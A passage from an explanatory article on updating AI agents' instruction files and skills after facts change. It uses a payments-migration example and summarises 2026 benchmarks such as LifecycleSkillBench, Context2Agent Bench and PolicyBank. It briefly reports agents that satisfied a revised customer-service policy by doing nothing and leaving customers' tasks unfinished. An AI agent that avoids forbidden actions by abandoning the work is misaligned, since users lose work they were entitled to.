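The comments removed nearly all the excess instructions without lowering the share of requirements met, but that share was only 44%. IFEval's own instructions, which also averaged 2.2 per task, met 85.6%. The commented sets were therefore the right size but must have contained many wrong guesses or lacked instructions the tasks needed.

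The hidden requirements also stayed fixed for all 51 rounds, so no instruction went stale, and any surplus instruction had been a duplicate or a mistake from the beginning. The experiment shows that recorded reasons help a maintainer remove surplus instructions, but it didn't test whether they help anyone revise a rule after the facts have changed, although that seems likely. Chakrabarti ran the 51-round version only once, and it included no rules that matter only once a year.

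In shorter runs on 64 tasks, the comments lost almost all their benefit when maintainers wrote them as free-form notes. An earlier free-text version had failed because the notes recorded what maintainers had done but not the results, so their successors continued with guesses that weren't working. Stronger models needed the comments more. Without them, Claude Opus 5 finished with 6.7 times as many instructions as IFEval's own set, while Haiku finished with 1.7 times as many.

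In the same form, the payments team's approval limit might read: "Ask a person to approve any payment to Beacon above 50,000 cents. Reason: finance wants to check payments over 500 dollars. Wrong if: Beacon stops taking cents." The last part states one of the rule's background facts, so whoever changes the unit next can search for it.

Teams that never recorded their reasons may be able to recover some of them. For 11 real instruction files, Chakrabarti had Claude Opus 5.5 read the version history and write a comment for every instruction. Another model then pruned the files, removing 17% of the instructions when it could see the comments and 6% when it couldn't. On real tasks, agents satisfied 44.2% of the applicable instructions with the version pruned with comments and 37.6% with the version pruned without them. They satisfied 42.1% with the untouched files, so most of the benefit came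 from avoiding bad deletions.

### Affected and protected tasks

Knowing a rule's purpose helps an agent choose an edit, but the edit may still break something else. *Agent Skills Under Change* (Yuan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for this problem, LifecycleSkillBench, and a method for editing skills, CoordinateClosure.

The benchmark pairs each change with affected tasks, which the agent must now do differently, and protected tasks, which must keep working as before. An update succeeds only if the product J = R × K × B × X is 1. R is 1 if every affected task works again, K is 1 if every protected task still works, B is 1 if the agent obeys the rules, and X is 1 if it produces the required output. Otherwise each is 0, so a single failure makes J 0. The output requirement matters because an agent can obey a new rule by doing nothing. In one test of customer-service agents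 under a revised policy, 28 of 44 runs contained no forbidden action, but only 10 finished the customer's task.

The researchers' example of a linked change is close to the payments case. A payment service renames an argument (a value that a program must supply) and also starts requiring the amount in a different unit. Updating the name in a skill that uses the service would fix only one of the resulting problems. The skill also needs a new conversion for the amount, and any worked examples that follow the old convention are now wrong. If the service's replies have changed too, the instructions for reading them need checking. Rules about other parts of the payment process should stay as they are.

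CoordinateClosure handles such a change in stages:

1. A model reads the skill and a notice of the change. It labels each edit as a matter of fact, interface (how to call a tool), execution conditions or policy, and gives the location, the replacement text and the parts that must not change.
2. A program follows a list of declared dependencies, each of which means "if you edit this, check that". Here the list would lead from the argument to the conversion and the examples.
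3. If a check fails, the model receives the location of the error and the requirement it broke, and tries again.
4. The agent replays affected and protected tasks with the edited skill. If any result is bad or unclear, the old version stays in use.
5. If the team needs to undo an update later, the program restores a saved version that passed its checks.

The researchers tested whether the labels help by comparing labelled edits with ordinary patches, which change the same text without labelling the type of change. Qwen3.7-Plus got 63 of 64 versions right at the first attempt with labels and 44 without. GLM-5.2 got 55 right with labels and 49 without. After the same automatic repairs, every version was correct with either format. Part of the difference came from formatting, because a program failed to read 11 of Qwen's ordinary patches and one of its labelled edits.

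The 64 versions came from four sequences of 16 linked updates, so they amount to far fewer than 64 independent tests. On another set of small tasks, the labels gave no advantage. First attempts succeeded in 6 of 16 cases with labels and 7 of 16 without, while rewriting the whole file succeeded every time.

Whole-file rewriting did worse when the file was large and updates were applied in sequence. In the second comparison, the full method kept all 64 versions correct, while rewriting kept 56 correct. All eight failures came from one mistake, which entered at the eighth update of one sequence and remained through the fifteenth. The mistake also got into a saved version that the team would have used for recovery. This result supports the worry about repeated rewriting, but the evidence is a single error. Rewriting also used more than twenty times as many tokens.

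*Δτ-Bench* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives broader evidence for editing over rebuilding. Its agents worked with a large collection of tools that went through six versions, as some tools were renamed and others split or merged. A program called STEWARD recorded which tools each skill depended on, edited the skills that needed changes, and set aside those whose tools were gone, in case the tools came back.

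| How the skills were maintained | Tasks completed, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Tasks completed, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Left unchanged | 33.9% | 39.6% |
| Rebuilt for each version | 34.6% | 39.0% |
| Edited for each version | 36.8% | 40.8% |

Editing was best for both models and cost less than rebuilding, but the differences were small. The researchers also designed every change so that the tools could still do the same things, so their test is closer to a rename than to a case where the right action becomes the wrong one.

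Yuan and colleagues acknowledge a more serious gap in their method. The checker follows only the dependencies someone has declared. In the payments file, nobody recorded that the approval limit depends on the unit, so after a notice that Beacon takes cents, the checker would go to the payment calls but leave the limit at 500. Replaying tasks would reveal the error only if one of them involved a payment of the right size. The notices in the main tests also specified each change so completely that a simple program could work out all 64 correct versions without a model, so those tests can't show whether a model would spot a consequence that a notice leaves out.

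### Changed and unchanged rules in customer service

In *Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026), a builder agent read more than 10,000 internal documents from a simulated airline and created a customer-support agent. The airline then changed its rules in five further stages. At each stage, the builder received new and edited documents without a list of changes and had to update the support agent. The researchers separately scored customer requests that depended on new, unchanged and changed rules.

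| Where the support agent found the rules | New | Unchanged | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original documents, through a search index | 47% | 41% | 34% |
| Original documents, through file-search commands | 56% | 52% | 45% |
| Notes written by the builder, through a search index | 49% | 45% | 46% |
| Notes written by the builder, through file-search commands | 57% | 56% | 51% |
| Prompts written by the builder | 57% | 54% | 51% |
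| A graph of linked facts | 59% | 53% | 55% |

Agents that worked from the original documents scored seven points lower on changed rules than on unchanged ones. For the other four designs, the difference ranged from five points lower to two points higher. The original documents keep the old version of a rule next to the new one, while a builder that maintains its own notes can overwrite the old version. Each of the three columns used different requests, so some of the gap between columns may reflect differences in difficulty. Comparisons between rows are more reliable because all six designs faced the same requests. The researchers tried each combination of builder and design only once.

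A few outdated versions of a rule did little harm. A support agent that had every rule it needed resolved about seven in ten requests, but only about one in three when it also had six or more outdated versions. Adding new rules without removing the old ones would eventually lead to the same problem.

Deleting a rule can go wrong too. In a related test at a simulated technology company, Devanathan and colleagues removed the clause that said which team handled exports of audit logs. The correct response was to leave the team blank or ask a person. Agents from six of the seven builders failed every one of these requests by sending them to a team called Eng Platform, which appeared only in a note marked as no longer applicable. A team that deletes a rule should therefore say what to do instead, even if that is to ask a person.

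*PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) addresses cases where the facts haven't changed but the written policy doesn't match what the company wants. The researchers used a benchmark in which agents serve airline and shop customers. One airline policy allows refunds under travel insurance for health or weather reasons, but the benchmark's expected answer also gives a refund for other unforeseen reasons. The researchers wrote 30 extra tasks around mismatches like this. After each task, their system, also called PolicyBank, reviewed the conversation and a developer's feedback, then revised its own notes on how to apply the policy.

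When Gemini 3 Pro served the airline's customers, the notes raised its success on the extra tasks from 1% to 74%. On the original tasks, most of which didn't need a new reading of the policy, success rose from 66% to 70%, so the agent changed its reading of some rules without getting worse at the rest. When the developer reported only whether the agent had passed, success on the extra tasks reached 31%. It reached 74% when the developer explained what the agent should have done, and 90% with clarifications written by a person.

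Even an explained correction could go too far at first. After learning that insurance covered more than illness and weather, the system relaxed the rule too much and approved a voluntary cancellation that didn't qualify. Feedback on that task led it to distinguish unforeseen reasons from voluntary ones. The cancellation task worked like one of Yuan and colleagues' protected tasks, because it showed that the correction had broken a case the old rule got right.

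*PolicyBank* also shows that when two sources disagree, somebody has to say which is right, because the disagreement alone doesn't show which one to follow. Its mismatches were between the benchmark's policy text and its answer key. Choi and colleagues treat the key as what the company wants and change how the agent reads the text. They note that benchmark designers would normally call the same mismatch an error in the key and correct the key to fit the text.

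### Temporal's two instruction files

*Using coding agents on a migration* (Oh and Ortman, 2026) gives a rare account of how a team retired rules. The team was at Temporal, a software company that moved its usage and billing data to a different database.

During the move, engineers found that a query returned negative totals for the biggest customers because the sums were too large for its number type. They corrected the query and put a short file in the same folder, instructing people and agents to convert the values to a wider type before adding them and naming the test that would fail otherwise. About a month later, the database column had a different type, so the conversion was no longer necessary. A colleague deleted the rule and the test together.

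Oh and Ortman say this worked because the rule mentioned a conversion that was no longer in the code, so anyone reading the change could see that the rule had expired. The test may also have helped, since anyone who removed the conversion while the test was still there would presumably have made the test fail, and would then have had to ask whether the rule still applied.

Nobody noticed at the time that the same migration had made another instruction file wrong, the one for adding a new kind of usage record. When Oh and Ortman published their account, that file still had instructions for agents to edit files the migration had deleted, and to build and test something that no longer existed.

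The team had better results with its temporary code. Engineers added a comment the day they wrote it, noting what the code was for and what to do with it after the migration. Weeks later, agents searched for these comments and used them as a list of what to delete. Oh and Ortman don't claim that this saved time, since they had nothing to compare it with. Two instruction files are also too few to show that naming a test keeps rules current, but naming one takes little effort and the reasoning behind it is sound.

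### A procedure for a bulk edit

These methods combine into a five-step procedure. Nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure, and some steps have much better evidence than others.

The first step, before editing any rules, is to list the facts that have changed. For the payments team, these are the short list of differences between the two systems, plus the facts that Beacon now holds the authoritative record and Atlas is read-only. Some evidence suggests that specific facts help. In the experiment on files that changed after an agent had read them, a general alert was much less useful than the updated text. The list is hard to compile well. One of Devanathan and colleagues' builders looked for changes by the date on each file, missed the newly added documents and did much worse at that stage. The people who run the new system should check the list, because people often don't write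 down facts like the change of unit.

The second step is to go through every rule, including those without the old name, and use the background-fact test to mark each one as keep, rename, reinterpret, reverse or delete. No experiment has tested this sorting. Yuan and colleagues' labels are similar, but they describe what has changed in the world rather than what to do with the rule, and their benefit was inconsistent. Numbering the rules first is a sensible precaution against losing any. *I cut my agent’s instruction file by 62% and kept every rule* (2026) describes how a developer reorganising 62 rules found that some he remembered as part of a skill existed only in private notes, so he would have lost them if he had worked from memory.

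Third, the agent should edit the rules, keeping a copy of the original. If only a name has changed, an ordinary program is safer than a model. The Rust project's *Agent instructions* require an agent that has to rename something in many places to look for a suitable rewriting tool and, if there is none, to ask before making the changes itself. This is one project's policy about tools for code, and it doesn't prove that the approach works. For the other rules, the agent should change one line at a time and leave the rest of the file alone. The comparisons by Yuan and Qiao and their colleagues support this for large files, though a short file may be safe to rewrite completely. The agent should also add a reason and a "wrong if" condition to each changed rule, although so far there is evidence for this only in pruning.

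The fourth step is to test the new rules on affected and protected tasks. Devanathan and colleagues included pairs of requests on either side of a limit, such as flight delays of 179 and 180 minutes, and the same method works for the approval rule.

| Task | Kind | Right result |
|---|---|---|
| Make a payment of 499 dollars | Affected | The agent uses Beacon and doesn't ask for approval |
| Make a payment of 501 dollars | Affected | The agent asks for approval, then uses Beacon |
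| Resolve a disagreement between the two systems | Affected | The agent accepts Beacon's record |
| Find a payment from 2024 | Protected | The agent finds it in Atlas |
| Find a payment from 2024 when Atlas drops the connection | Protected | The agent tries again |

The rules that the bulk replacement produced should fail the tasks with the 499-dollar payment and the searches for old payments. The last task would also show if a team had deleted the retry rule too hastily. This step has the best support, though only from small tests. In one, Yuan and colleagues prepared 15 faulty updates and a correct one, and replaying tasks rejected all 15 and accepted the correct one. Each task should run several times, because an agent with two contradictory rules may happen to follow the right one. Checking that the file contains the expected lines can't replace running the tasks. The developer with 62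 rules notes that his checker still reports success if someone adds a line that contradicts the others.

Fifth, an agent should send disputed reversals to the rule's owner. Suppose the engineers say that Beacon's record is now authoritative, but the finance department wants to rely on Atlas until its auditors have approved the new system. More reading won't show the agent which of them decides. It should send the owner the old rule, the changed fact and the proposed wording, and ask for a decision and the reason for it. The reason is probably worth asking for, since explained corrections worked far better than a bare pass or fail in *PolicyBank*. Chakrabarti also recommends that a person approve deletions and that automatic pruning exclude safety rules, but hasn't tested either precaution.

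It helps if a rule's owner is easy to find. The Rust project requires every rule in an agent's file to come from documentation written for people, so a dispute about the agent's version can go to whoever maintains the original.

While the team waits for an answer, keeping the old version, as CoordinateClosure does, is a reasonable default only if the old rule is harmless. An outdated instruction to write to Atlas only causes an error. But if a change of units has raised the approval limit a hundredfold, the team should suspend large payments until the owner replies.
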